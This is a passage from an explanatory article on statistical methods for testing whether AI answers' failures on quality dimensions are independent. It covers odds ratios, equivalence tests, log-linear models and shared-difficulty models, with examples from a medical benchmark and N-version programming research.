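Small counts also make the odds ratio unstable, and a zero in any cell can make it zero or infinite. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable users, handles zeros by adding 0.5 to every cell, a standard fix. In one comparison of two chatbots, the resulting odds ratio was 5.10, but Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.497. Both figures fit counts of 100 out of 100 responses for one chatbot and 98 out of 100 for the other, so a difference of two responses produced the large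 odds ratio.

### A confidence interval for the odds ratio

A confidence interval shows both the strength of the dependence and the uncertainty about it. For the odds ratio, the usual method is to work with its natural logarithm, whose standard error depends on the four counts:

standard error = √(1/90 + 1/110 + 1/160 + 1/640) = 0.167.

The natural logarithm of 3.27 is 1.186. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then exponentiating, gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.36 to 4.54. The constructed data therefore rule out weak dependence as well as independence.

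The smallest count contributes most to the standard error, so when joint failures are rare, the precision of the result depends mainly on how many the evaluator finds. The formula also treats answers as independent draws. If the evaluator counts several citations from one answer, those are not independent, and an interval that ignores this grouping is usually too narrow.

### The medical risk-of-bias benchmark

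In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a chi-square test to check whether language models' decisions depend on finding the right evidence. Ten models assessed the risk of bias in clinical trials, meaning whether flaws in how a trial was run could have distorted its results. Each model received 1,048 items from 659 trials. For every item, it read an extract from the trial report, selected the sentences relevant to one type of bias, and then judged the risk. Experts had already done both the selection and the judgment.

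Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's sentences and the experts' by dividing the number of sentences in both selections by the number in either. They classed the evidence as strong if the overlap was at least 0.8. This threshold is demanding, because a model that selected the one correct sentence and one unnecessary sentence would score 0.5. The "weak evidence" group therefore includes cases in which the model found everything it needed.

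They then cross-tabulated strong and weak evidence with correct and incorrect decisions. At the 5% level, they rejected independence for nine of the ten models, all except Google's Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.0675). Testing ten models makes at least one false alarm more likely, so a stricter test would divide the 5% threshold by ten, to 0.5%. Independence would then be rejected for only seven models, because Llama 4 Maverick and Baichuan M2 would also miss the threshold.

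The paper gives p-values but not the tables behind them. For two of the models, it's possible to find counts that reproduce the published rates and p-values, and to calculate odds ratios from them:

| Model | Correct with strong evidence | Correct with weak evidence | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 284 of 370 (76.8%) | 485 of 678 (71.5%) | 1.31 (0.98 to 1.76) | 0.0675 |
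| Llama 4 Maverick | 256 of 330 (77.6%) | 506 of 718 (70.5%) | 1.45 (1.07 to 1.97) | 0.0165 |

The results for Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were similar. Accuracy was higher when the evidence was strong, by about 5 percentage points for Gemini and 7 for Llama, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. The dependence was weak for both, with phi at 0.06 and 0.07 respectively. For the six models with p-values below 0.0001, phi must have been at least about 0.12.

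Huang and colleagues warn that dependence doesn't show that the evidence caused the correct decisions. Depending on the model, 31.6% to 48.3% of all decisions were correct despite weak evidence. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged a trial of treatments for a skin disease to have a low risk of bias, but the two sentences it selected as evidence didn't include the one the experts had relied on. A clearly written trial report could also make it easier both to find the evidence and to judge the risk, which would produce dependence even if the model ignored its selected sentences when deciding.

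A further experiment tested the effect of evidence more directly by giving one model only the experts' sentences. Its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% when it had the whole extract and selected sentences itself. If accuracy depended only on the quality of the evidence, it should have risen. But the experts' sentences may have lacked context that the model needed, and the comparison rests on a single run, so the result doesn't rule out a causal effect of evidence on accuracy.

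### Why a non-significant result does not show independence

Gemini 3 Flash's interval includes 1, which would mean no dependence, but it also extends above 1.45, the estimate for Llama 4 Maverick, where the test detected dependence. The data therefore do not establish that Gemini 3 Flash's decisions were independent of its evidence.

A non-significant result often means only that the sample was too small. With 50 answers drawn from a population with the same proportions as the constructed data, a chi-square test would miss the dependence about 60% of the time. *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* reports that people who conclude two treatments are equivalent because the difference between them is non-significant may have up to a 95% chance of being wrong.

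Shishkina, Farmus and Cribbie (2018), in *Testing for a lack of relationship among categorical variables*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which two variables were associated. With 50 cases, reading a non-significant chi-square as "no association" would have led researchers to that false conclusion more often than any of the three alternative methods tested, and with 1,000 cases, less often than any of them. When researchers read the chi-square this way, a smaller sample makes them more likely to miss a real association and conclude that the variables are independent.

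In another field, *Quality of Descriptive Information on Cultural Heritage Objects* (2026) used chi-square to test whether its quality dimensions were distinct, and found no evidence that they weren't. But the test covered only 51 types of problem, so it could easily have missed moderate dependence. Two pairs had chi-square values of 9.50 and 9.07, which correspond to phi values of 0.43 and 0.42. The study attributed its highest values largely to how it had defined the dimensions and to how rarely some of them occurred. That may be right, but rare categories make chi-square unreliable, so the result is also weak evidence for independence.

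### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator starts by assuming that the dependence is large enough to matter, and concludes otherwise only if the data rule that out. It takes three steps:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a range of odds ratios close enough to 1 to be unimportant.
2. Calculate the confidence interval for the odds ratio.
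3. Conclude that the failures are approximately independent only if the whole interval lies inside the chosen range.

Drug regulators use the same rule to decide whether two treatments are equally effective. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% interval to lie within the margin, which limits the chance of a false finding of equivalence to 2.5%.

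The range should depend on how much dependence would change a decision. With marginal rates of 20% and 25%, an odds ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 means 44 to 57 answers in 1,000 fail on both dimensions, compared with 50 under independence. The range is reasonable if a team can tolerate that much error in its estimates.

The constructed data fail this test, because their interval runs from 2.36 to 4.54. But 1,000 answers would be too few to establish approximate independence even if there were exactly 50 joint failures, as independence predicts. The odds ratio would then be 1, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.43, and it would take about 2,600 answers or more for the interval to fit inside the range. Since real samples rarely match the expected counts exactly, an evaluator would need about 7,000 answers to have an 80% chance of passing when the failures are independent.

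The test is meaningless if the range is too wide. One of the methods that Shishkina and colleagues studied squares the difference between the observed and expected proportions in each cell, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The suggested limit is 0.15, though they advise researchers to choose their own. The constructed data have 80% more joint failures than expected, but they score 0.08 and would pass. They would also pass under the limit of 0.40 that the simulations used for Cramér's V, which in a two-by-two table is phi without its sign. For rarer failures, the first method can't detect dependence with a limit of 0.15. If two dimensions fail on 10% and 4% of answers, and every failure on the second is also a failure on the first, the score is only 0.072.

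In *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, Ostrovski (2026) offers a version based on the ratio of observed to expected proportions in each cell, which makes it more sensitive to rare joint failures. But in simulations it was sometimes unreliable when an expected proportion was close to zero. In the worst cases, it wrongly found approximate independence 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%, so Ostrovski advises caution if any category is very rare.

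Random grading errors are another risk because they can weaken a real correlation between failures, which makes a false finding of independence more likely. Similarly, according to the EMA draft, flaws in a trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of equivalence more likely.

### Why almost everything is significant in a huge sample

With enough data, a significance test detects dependence too weak to matter. If the 761,495 citations that Seo and colleagues graded were all separate draws, any phi above 0.0022 would be significant at the 5% level. With marginal rates of 20% and 25%, a phi of 0.0022 means a joint failure rate of 5.04% instead of the 5% expected under independence. Quality dimensions are almost never that close to independent, so a sample this large will almost always give a significant result.

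The confidence interval is more useful here. An odds ratio of 1.05 in a sample of that size, with the same marginal rates, would have an interval from about 1.04 to 1.06. The departure from independence would be statistically significant, but the interval would lie well between 0.8 and 1.25. The evaluator could correctly report that the failures are dependent, but too weakly to matter.

*Analysis of the Trends of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus in Gauteng Public Hospitals* deals with the problem by reporting Cramér's V alongside chi-square and calling any V up to 0.10 negligible. Such labels can mislead when failures are rare. In the earlier example with marginal rates of 2% and 2.5%, phi is 0.045, a negligible value on this scale, but joint failures are three times as common as they would be if the two dimensions failed independently.

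### How many answers are needed when joint failures are rare

When joint failures are rare, detecting dependence between two dimensions requires a large sample, even if the dependence is strong. Suppose one dimension fails on 6% of answers and the other on 7%, and a team wants to know whether the joint failure rate is twice the 0.42% expected under independence.

About 2,000 answers would be enough to detect a joint failure rate twice as high as expected under independence. If the two dimensions failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 8.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a chi-square test would need at least 14 to reach significance at the 5% level. If the true rate were double, the expected number would be 16.8, and the team would find 14 or more about 80% of the time. Detecting a 50% increase with the same reliability would require about 7,300 answers.

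These figures assume a random sample of separate answers, not one chosen because the answers already look bad.

Finding no joint failures in a small sample is also weak evidence that failing on one dimension makes failing on the other less likely. If the two dimensions failed independently, a sample of 500 answers would contain only 2.1 joint failures on average, and about 12% of such samples would contain none.

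## Testing three or more dimensions together

For two dimensions, comparing the joint failure count with its expected value is a complete test of independence, because the totals leave only one count free to vary. For three dimensions, the number of answers and the marginal counts leave four of the eight exclusive regions free, so there are four conditions to check. With A, B and C again standing for failures on faithfulness, source quality and fit, they are:

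- P(A and B) = P(A)P(B)
- P(A and C) = P(A)P(C)
- P(B and C) = P(B)P(C)
- P(A and B and C) = P(A)P(B)P(C)

Pairwise independence requires the first three conditions. Mutual independence requires all four, so the chance of failing on one dimension stays the same whatever happens on the others. Comparing the share of answers that fail on everything with the product of the marginal rates tests only the last condition. Seo and colleagues concluded from that comparison alone that their three dimensions fail independently.

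### A triple count that matches while the pairs do not

Suppose a second set of 1,000 answers has the same marginal counts as the first: 200 unfaithful answers, 250 with poor sources and 100 with poor fit. The overlaps are different:

| Dimensions on which the answer fails | Answers | Expected if independent | Joint-to-expected ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
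| Faithfulness and query fit | 32 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Source quality and query fit | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The failures are not independent, even though the number of answers that fail on all three dimensions is exactly the number expected under independence. Of the answers with poor sources, 12% are unfaithful, compared with 22.7% of those with adequate sources. Unfaithful answers are also nearly twice as likely as faithful ones to miss what the user asked (16% versus 8.5%).

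The number of answers that fail on all three dimensions matches the number expected under independence because the departures in the three pairs cancel. Failures on both faithfulness and source quality are 20 fewer than expected. If that shortage were spread evenly over answers with good and poor fit, a tenth of it, or 2 answers, would be missing from the answers that fail on all three. By the same reasoning, the 12 extra failures on both faithfulness and fit add a quarter of 12, or 3 answers, and the shortage of 5 failures on both source quality and fit removes a fifth of 5, or 1 answer. The total effect is −2 + 3 − 1 = 0.

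The part of the triple count left over after this calculation is the Lancaster interaction. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013) used it to build a test for three variables in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*. The interaction is zero whenever one variable is independent of the other two taken together. Sejdinovic et al. warn that it can also be zero when no variable is independent of the other two, as in these data, where every dimension is linked to at least one other.

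Course notes from the University of Washington give a more trivial case, where one of the three events never happens. If the threshold for fit were so lenient that no answer failed, the observed and expected counts of triple failures would both be zero, however strongly the other two dimensions were linked.

### Independent pairs with a dependent triple

Checking only pairs of dimensions can also miss a dependence among three. Cut the Knot's *Mutually (Jointly) Independent Events* describes an example by the mathematician S. N. Bernstein in which an urn holds four balls, numbered 110, 101, 011 and 000. If each digit is the result on one dimension, with 1 for a failure, and each ball stands for 250 answers, then 500 of the 1,000 answers fail on each dimension. Each pair of dimensions fails together on 250 answers, as independence predicts. But no answer fails on all three, although independence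 predicts 125.

In Bernstein's second example, zeros count as failures instead. Each pair of dimensions is still independent, but 250 answers fail on all three, twice the expected number. In both versions, the results on any two dimensions determine the result on the third, so the three together are not independent.

Kopanov (2024) extends the idea to any number of events from three up, with examples in which every smaller group is mutually independent but the full set is not. An evaluator with five dimensions could find that every pair, triple and group of four satisfies the product rule and still be wrong to conclude that all five are independent. Such exact patterns are probably rare in graded answers, because most causes that make three failures coincide would also make pairs of them coincide.

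The difference between pairwise and mutual independence can greatly change an estimate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Independence* (2015) discusses the DNA evidence in the O. J. Simpson murder trial, where the prosecution multiplied the frequencies of five genetic markers to get odds of 1 in 170 million that a random person would match. That calculation requires the markers to be mutually independent. If they were only pairwise independent, the best available bound would come from multiplying the frequencies of the two rarest markers, 1 in 170 and 1 in 100, so the chance of a match could be as high as 1 in 17,000. Without any independence, it could be as high as 1 in 170.

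### Log-linear models

Log-linear models test the four conditions in an organized way. Under mutual independence, the expected count in each region is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log(expected count) = constant + faithfulness term + source term + fit term.

The three terms reproduce the marginal rates. An evaluator can then add a term for any pair, which lets those two failures occur together more or less often than the product rule allows. Finally, the evaluator can add a term for all three. The G statistic from the two-dimensional test measures how far each model's expected counts are from the observed ones. Its threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, which here means the number of conditions the model imposes.

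The table below applies the models to the 1,000 answers from the opening section, 30 of which fail on all three dimensions.

| Pairs linked in the model | Degrees of freedom | 5% threshold | G | Predicted triple failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (mutual independence) | 4 | 9.49 | 117.3 | 5.0 |
| Faithfulness–source | 3 | 7.81 | 68.5 | 9.0 |
| Faithfulness–fit | 3 | 7.81 | 66.1 | 12.5 |
| Source–fit | 3 | 7.81 | 84.7 | 10.0 |
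| Faithfulness–source and faithfulness–fit | 2 | 5.99 | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| All three pairs | 1 | 3.84 | 0.3 | 31.2 |
| All three pairs, plus a three-way interaction | 0 | – | 0 | 30.0 |

The first row tests all four conditions at once. G is 117.3, far above 9.49, so the evaluator can reject mutual independence. The evaluator can also reject it for the second set of answers, where G is 24.7 even though the triple count matches perfectly.

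To test a particular link, the evaluator compares two models that differ only by that link. As *Loglinear and Logit Models for Contingency Tables* explains, the drop in G has its own chi-square threshold, based on the difference in degrees of freedom. Four comparisons are useful here:

1. **Mutual independence against one linked pair.** Adding the faithfulness–source link lowers G by 48.8, the same value as in the two-by-two test, because it asks the same question.
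2. **One linked pair against all the data.** This tests whether the remaining dimension is independent of the other two taken together. With faithfulness and source quality linked, G is still 68.5, so fit is not independent of them.
3. **Two linked pairs against three.** Adding the source–fit link to the fifth row lowers G by 17.0. Source quality and fit are therefore linked even among answers with the same result on faithfulness, which the simple two-by-two test can't show.
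4. **Three linked pairs against a three-way interaction.** This tests whether the link between two dimensions changes with the result on the third. The drop is only 0.3, so there is no evidence that it does.

Sejdinovic and colleagues illustrate a three-way interaction with coffee, which gets sweeter only if you both add sugar and stir. In the constructed data, the odds ratio between faithfulness and source failures is 2.25 among answers with poor fit and 2.90 among those with good fit. A three-way interaction would mean that these odds ratios really differ, but with only 100 poor-fit answers, chance could easily produce a larger gap.

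The 30 observed triple failures are six times as many as mutual independence predicts, but the model with only pairwise links predicts 31.2. A large excess of triple failures is therefore not evidence of a three-way effect. Whether there is such an effect also depends on the scale. The Lancaster interaction adds departures from independence instead of multiplying odds, and on that scale the pairs account for 16.5 of the 25 excess triple failures, leaving 8.5. An evaluator who reports a three-way interaction should say which definition applies.

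If a model doesn't fit, the adjusted residual of each region shows where. This is the region's observed count minus its expected count, divided by the standard error of that difference. Penn State's course notes treat residuals above 2 in size as a sign of poor fit when a table has few cells. Under mutual independence, the residual for triple failures is 11.7 in the original answers and 0 in the second set. But the second set has residuals of −3.7 for answers that fail only on faithfulness and source quality, 3.5 for those that fail only on faithfulness and fit, and 4.0 for those that fail only on source quality.

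In very large samples, these tests tend to favor the most complicated model. *Loglinear and Logit Models for Contingency Tables* describes alternatives that penalize complexity, including the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Here, BIC is G minus the product of the degrees of freedom and the natural logarithm of the sample size. Lower values are better. For the original answers, BIC is −6.6 with all three pairs linked, 0 with the three-way interaction, and 3.5 with the two links in the fifth row, so it also selects the model with all three pairs.

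### A permutation test

A permutation test makes the same comparison without relying on a chi-square threshold. The evaluator arranges the grades in a table with one row per answer and one column per dimension, then follows these steps:

1. Leave the faithfulness column alone, shuffle the source-quality column, and shuffle the fit column separately.
2. Count how many rows now fail on all three dimensions.
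3. Repeat this 9,999 times.
4. Add one to the number of shuffles with at least as many triple failures as the real data, and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value.

Shuffling keeps the marginal counts at 200, 250 and 100 but breaks any connection between the columns. The shuffled data have 5 triple failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. A count of 30 would practically never occur, so the p-value for the original answers would be 0.0001, the smallest that 9,999 shuffles can give.

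*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that for two variables, this kind of test limits false alarms to the chosen rate whatever statistic the evaluator computes. If the variables are independent, a shuffled dataset is just as likely as the real one. The same reasoning applies to three columns shuffled separately. But the statistic determines which kinds of dependence the test can find. In the second set of answers, more than half the shuffles would have at least 5 triple failures, so a test that counts only those would find nothing. Recalculating G from all eight regions after each shuffle solves the problem.

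Shuffling only the fit column instead tests whether fit is independent of faithfulness and source quality taken together. If the data combine different models or subjects, the evaluator may also need to shuffle within each group.

### Total correlation

Total correlation summarizes all the dependence in one number. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the combined results:

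total correlation = H(A) + H(B) + H(C) − H(A, B, C).

Total correlation is the sum of the dimensions' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only under mutual independence. In the original answers, the entropies for faithfulness, source quality and fit are 0.722, 0.811 and 0.469 bits, which add up to 2.002. The joint entropy, calculated over the eight regions, is 1.918 bits, so the total correlation is about 0.085 bits. It is 0.018 bits for the second set of answers and 1 bit for either of Bernstein's examples, where knowing two results removes all uncertainty about the third.

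Dividing G for mutual independence by twice the number of answers gives the total correlation in nats, just as the same division gives mutual information for two dimensions. Total correlation measures the strength of the dependence, though small samples inflate the estimate a little. With 1,000 answers and three independent dimensions, the estimate would average about 0.003 bits instead of zero.

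Its main weakness is that it doesn't show the direction of the dependence or which dimensions are responsible. Dimensions that fail together less often than independence predicts can produce the same value as dimensions that fail together more often, so the value needs to be reported with the joint failure rates.

### Exact tests for the overlap of several sets

*Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2015) extends Fisher's exact test to check whether several lists of genes share more members than chance would produce. It also introduces a software package for the test, SuperExactTest. For three sets of failures, the test calculates the probability of each possible overlap between the first two sets and multiplies it by the probability that the third set contains the observed number of those items. The sum of these products is the exact probability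 of the observed triple overlap. Evaluators can use the test when the expected triple count is too small for a chi-square test.

However, the test has the same limitation as counting triple failures after each shuffle. Wang and colleagues say that the smaller overlaps are "not of interest" in their model, which averages over every possible value of them. The second set of answers would not give a significant result, because its triple count is exactly as expected. A significant result also doesn't show that the full overlap needs an explanation beyond the pairs. In one application, seven published lists of cancer genes had nine genes in common, about 57 billion times the number expected if the lists were random samples of human genes. But every pair of lists also overlapped at least eleven times as much as expected, so the pairwise overlaps may explain much of the overlap among all seven.

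Wang and colleagues also simulated what happens when some items are more likely than others to enter every set. They drew three sets, of 200, 300 and 400 items, from a population of 1,000 in which 100 items had twice the usual weight. The overlap was significant at the 5% level in 17.8% of simulations, compared with 3.6% when all items had equal weight. They count these results as false positives because they drew each set separately. In an evaluation of AI answers, though, the 100 items would be answers more prone to every kind of failure, and the resulting overlap would be the dependence that the test is meant to detect.

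### More dimensions and sparse regions

With d dimensions, mutual independence imposes 2^d − d − 1 conditions, which is 4 for three dimensions, 11 for four and 57 for six. Each added dimension also spreads the same answers over more regions. Suppose six dimensions each fail on 10% of 1,000 answers. If they are independent, 42 of the 64 regions have an expected count below 1, and the expected number of answers that fail on all six is 0.001. A single such answer would be a thousand times the expected number, but it could be a grading mistake.

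Sparse regions make the G-test unreliable. *Loglinear and Logit Models for Contingency Tables* cautions that its chi-square threshold may be inaccurate when the average count per region is below 5. The threshold is usually more accurate for the difference between two models' G values, so testing one link at a time is safer than testing the whole table. A permutation test also avoids the problem.

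Adding 0.5 to every count, the usual fix for a zero in a two-by-two table, works badly with many regions. The book chapter advises against it for models simpler than the one that fits every region exactly, because it smooths the data too much. With 64 regions, it would add 32 imaginary answers, including half an answer in the region where only 0.001 is expected. It's better to try several ways of handling the zeros and check whether the conclusion changes.

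Evaluators should also distinguish regions that happen to be empty from regions that cannot contain any cases. Suppose graders check whether a link works and whether the linked page is relevant. If they automatically fail dead links on relevance, no citation can have a dead link and still pass on relevance. The evaluator should exclude that region from the fit and adjust the degrees of freedom. Otherwise, dependence created by the grading rule would look like a property of the AI system.

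With many dimensions, a practical fallback is to examine only the pairs. *Intervene*, a tool for comparing sets of genes or genomic regions, offers heat maps of pairwise overlaps for this reason. Its example compares 24 types of mouse cell and tissue, which form 276 pairs but more than 16 million possible Venn diagram regions. Pairs can't reveal a pattern like Bernstein's, so an evaluator who checks only pairs can report pairwise results but not mutual independence.

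### Correcting for several tests

If an evaluator tests four true conditions at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of rejecting at least one is 18.5%. With 57 true conditions, the evaluator should expect almost three false rejections.

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as with the ten models in the medical benchmark, is called the Bonferroni correction. Holm's method gives the same protection but finds more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. In the second set of answers, chi-square tests give these results for the three pairs:

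| Pair of dimensions | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 0.0003 | 0.0167 | Dependent |
| Faithfulness and query fit | 0.0016 | 0.0250 | Dependent |
| Source quality and query fit | 0.22 | 0.0500 | Not established |

Evaluators running dozens of exploratory tests may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. This allows some false alarms but misses fewer real links.

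These corrections raise the chance of missing real dependence. An evaluator who wants to show approximate independence should run an equivalence test on each of the four conditions and require all of them to pass. No correction is needed in that case, because a single failed test blocks the conclusion.

### A procedure for three or more dimensions

1. **Count every region.** Publish all the counts, including the answers with no faults, and compare them with the counts expected under mutual independence. Use the G-test if the expected counts are large enough, and otherwise a permutation test based on all the regions.
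2. **Test each pair.** Use the inclusive overlaps and Holm's method. Do this even if the overall test is not significant, because a strong link in one pair can be hard to detect when the test covers several conditions at once.
3. **Test the higher-order terms.** Compare the model with all pairs linked with one that also has a three-way interaction. With more dimensions, stop adding terms when the regions become too sparse to estimate them.
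4. **Report the size of each effect.** Give an odds ratio and confidence interval for each pair, the joint-to-expected ratio for the full overlap, and the total correlation.

The ratio for triple failures also needs an interval. If the count follows a Poisson distribution and the expected number is exact, the 30 triple failures in the original answers give a ratio of 6, with a 95% interval from about 4.0 to 8.6. The 5 in the second set give a ratio of 1, with an interval from about 0.3 to 2.3. A perfect match in 1,000 answers tests only one condition for independence, and even for that condition, the true rate of triple failure could be less than half or more than twice the expected rate.

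## How a shared cause raises the joint failure rate

Statistical tests can show that failures occur together, but not why. One simple explanation is that some questions are harder than others. If a hard question raises the chance of failure on two dimensions, the joint failure rate will be higher than the product of the marginal rates, even if neither failure affects the other.

### The covariance formula

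Suppose that a question gives an AI system a chance *a* of writing an unfaithful answer and a chance *b* of citing a poor source. Both chances vary from question to question. Suppose also that the two failures are independent once we know the question, which is a form of conditional independence. The joint failure rate then follows in three steps:

1. For any one question, the chance of both failures is *ab*.
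2. Over all questions, the joint failure rate is the average of *ab*, written E(*ab*). The marginal failure rates are the averages E(*a*) and E(*b*).
3. By definition, the covariance of *a* and *b* is E(*ab*) − E(*a*)E(*b*). Rearranging this gives

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The covariance is therefore the gap between the joint failure rate and the expected joint rate. It is positive if questions that are risky for faithfulness also tend to be risky for source quality, and negative if they tend to be safe for source quality.

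The covariance is zero if the risks on the two dimensions have no linear relationship, which is always the case when one of the risks is the same for every question. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) make this point about two-channel safety systems in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*. If difficulty doesn't vary for one channel, the two channels fail independently, however much it varies for the other.

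### One hard question in ten

Suppose one question in ten is hard, with an 80% chance of failure on each dimension, and the other nine have a 5% chance. The marginal failure rate on each dimension is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%. If failures were independent, two dimensions would fail together on 1.56% of answers (12.5% × 12.5%). The actual rate is

0.1 × 0.80² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.066, or 6.6%,

which is 4.2 times the expected rate. The covariance accounts for the other 5.06 percentage points. Nearly all the joint failures come from hard questions: in 1,000 answers, about 64 come from the 100 hard questions and about 2 from the 900 easy ones. Among the easy questions alone, the failures are independent.

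The ratio is much higher for three dimensions, and higher again for four:

| Dimensions | All fail | Expected if independent | Joint-to-expected ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6.6% | 1.56% | 4.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.195% | 26 | 64 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.024% | 168 | 512 |

The ratio grows because each failure is evidence that the question was hard. Before we see any grades, the chance that a question is hard is 10%. After one failure, that chance is 64%, which raises the chance of failure on a second dimension from 12.5% to 53%. After two failures, the chance that the question is hard is 97%, and the chance of a third failure is 77%. If the dimensions failed independently, the chance of each further failure would stay at 12.5%, so every added dimension raises the ratio.

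Each added dimension can multiply the ratio by at most 80/12.5 = 6.4, because the chance of another failure can't exceed 80%, the rate for hard questions. The joint failure rate also can't exceed the marginal rate of 12.5%, which sets the ceilings in the last column. The joint failure rate falls with each added dimension, but the expected rate falls much faster.

Shared difficulty also leaves more answers without any fault. With three dimensions, 77.2% of answers pass on everything, compared with 67.0% under independence.

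Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint failure rate of two AI models as the product of their error rates plus a term that depends on the correlation between their errors. In the notation used here, this is

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + φ√(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))).

In the hard-question example, φ is 0.46 and the second term is again 5.06 percentage points. The formula with φ holds for any two failures and requires no assumption about the questions, so it gives the size of the excess but not its cause. The covariance formula shows that the excess comes from differences between questions, but only if the failures are independent given the question.

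### Trade-offs, and causes that cancel

Joint failures fall below the expected rate if a shared cause makes one failure more likely and the other less likely. Suppose a system quotes its sources at length on half of all questions, which gives each answer a 5% chance of being unfaithful and a 35% chance of missing what the user asked. On the other half it writes freely, which reverses the two figures. Each marginal failure rate is 20%, so independence predicts that 4% of answers fail on both. But if the failures are independent within each half, the joint failure rate is 5% × 35% = 1.75% in both halves and therefore overall. The covariance is −2.25 percentage points and the joint-to-expected ratio is 0.44.

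A trade-off and a shared difficulty can also cancel out. Suppose one question in 16 is hard, with an 80% chance of failure on each dimension, and the rest divide evenly between the two kinds in the trade-off example. Both marginal failure rates are now 23.75%, and the joint failure rate is 5.64%, exactly the rate expected under independence. Even with unlimited data, no test on the two-by-two table could detect the system's serious weakness on hard questions or its strong trade-off on the others. A ratio of 1 can therefore be correct for the overall rates without being evidence that the dimensions lack shared causes.

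### The same problem in redundant software

Engineers worked out this mathematics in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, a few moderately reliable ones would make an extremely reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development is not enough to justify that assumption. They imagined a population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. If we draw two programs at random from this population, they fail independently on any given input. Over all inputs, though, the chance that both fail is

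E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ).

Here each input is equally difficult for both programs, so the covariance between their failures equals the variance of that difficulty, θ, which can't be negative. The two programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under conditions chosen at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under the other. Overall, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

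They also point out that a low failure rate doesn't imply independence, because independence depends on how much the rate varies across inputs. Lacking data, they assumed a distribution in which 99% of inputs cause no programs to fail and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. The average failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, yet two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. An engineer would need 17 versions, instead of the 5 that suffice under independence, to bring the voting system's failure rate below one in a billion.

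*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a smaller example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Adding a second program as a backup reduces the failure rate only to 0.37%, whereas it would fall to 0.0034% if the two programs failed independently.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. Covariance can be negative, so two programs could in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller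 calculated a positive correlation between difficulties in data from one experiment and a negative one in data from another, in which the experimenters had planted the errors. They call the negative case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The experiment with the positive correlation tested independence directly. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program. It had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program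 had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the 241 values in each output with those from a separate, heavily tested program, and counted any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs.

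To calculate how often programs should coincide by chance, they used each program's own failure rate, pᵢ. Under independence, the chance that no program fails on an input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and the chance that exactly one fails follows in the same way. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance P that two or more fail. With n tests and K observed coincidences, their test statistic was

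z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P)).

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) uses the published failure rates to calculate an expected count of 127 joint failures under independence. The observed count was 1,255, almost ten times as many. The z-statistic, which is the difference between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations, was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the chosen significance level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

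The dependence varied widely between pairs of programs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Programs 6 and 22, also from different universities, failed together 15 times when 11 would be expected under independence, a difference that chance could easily explain. An overall test can therefore reject independence even when some pairs fail almost independently.

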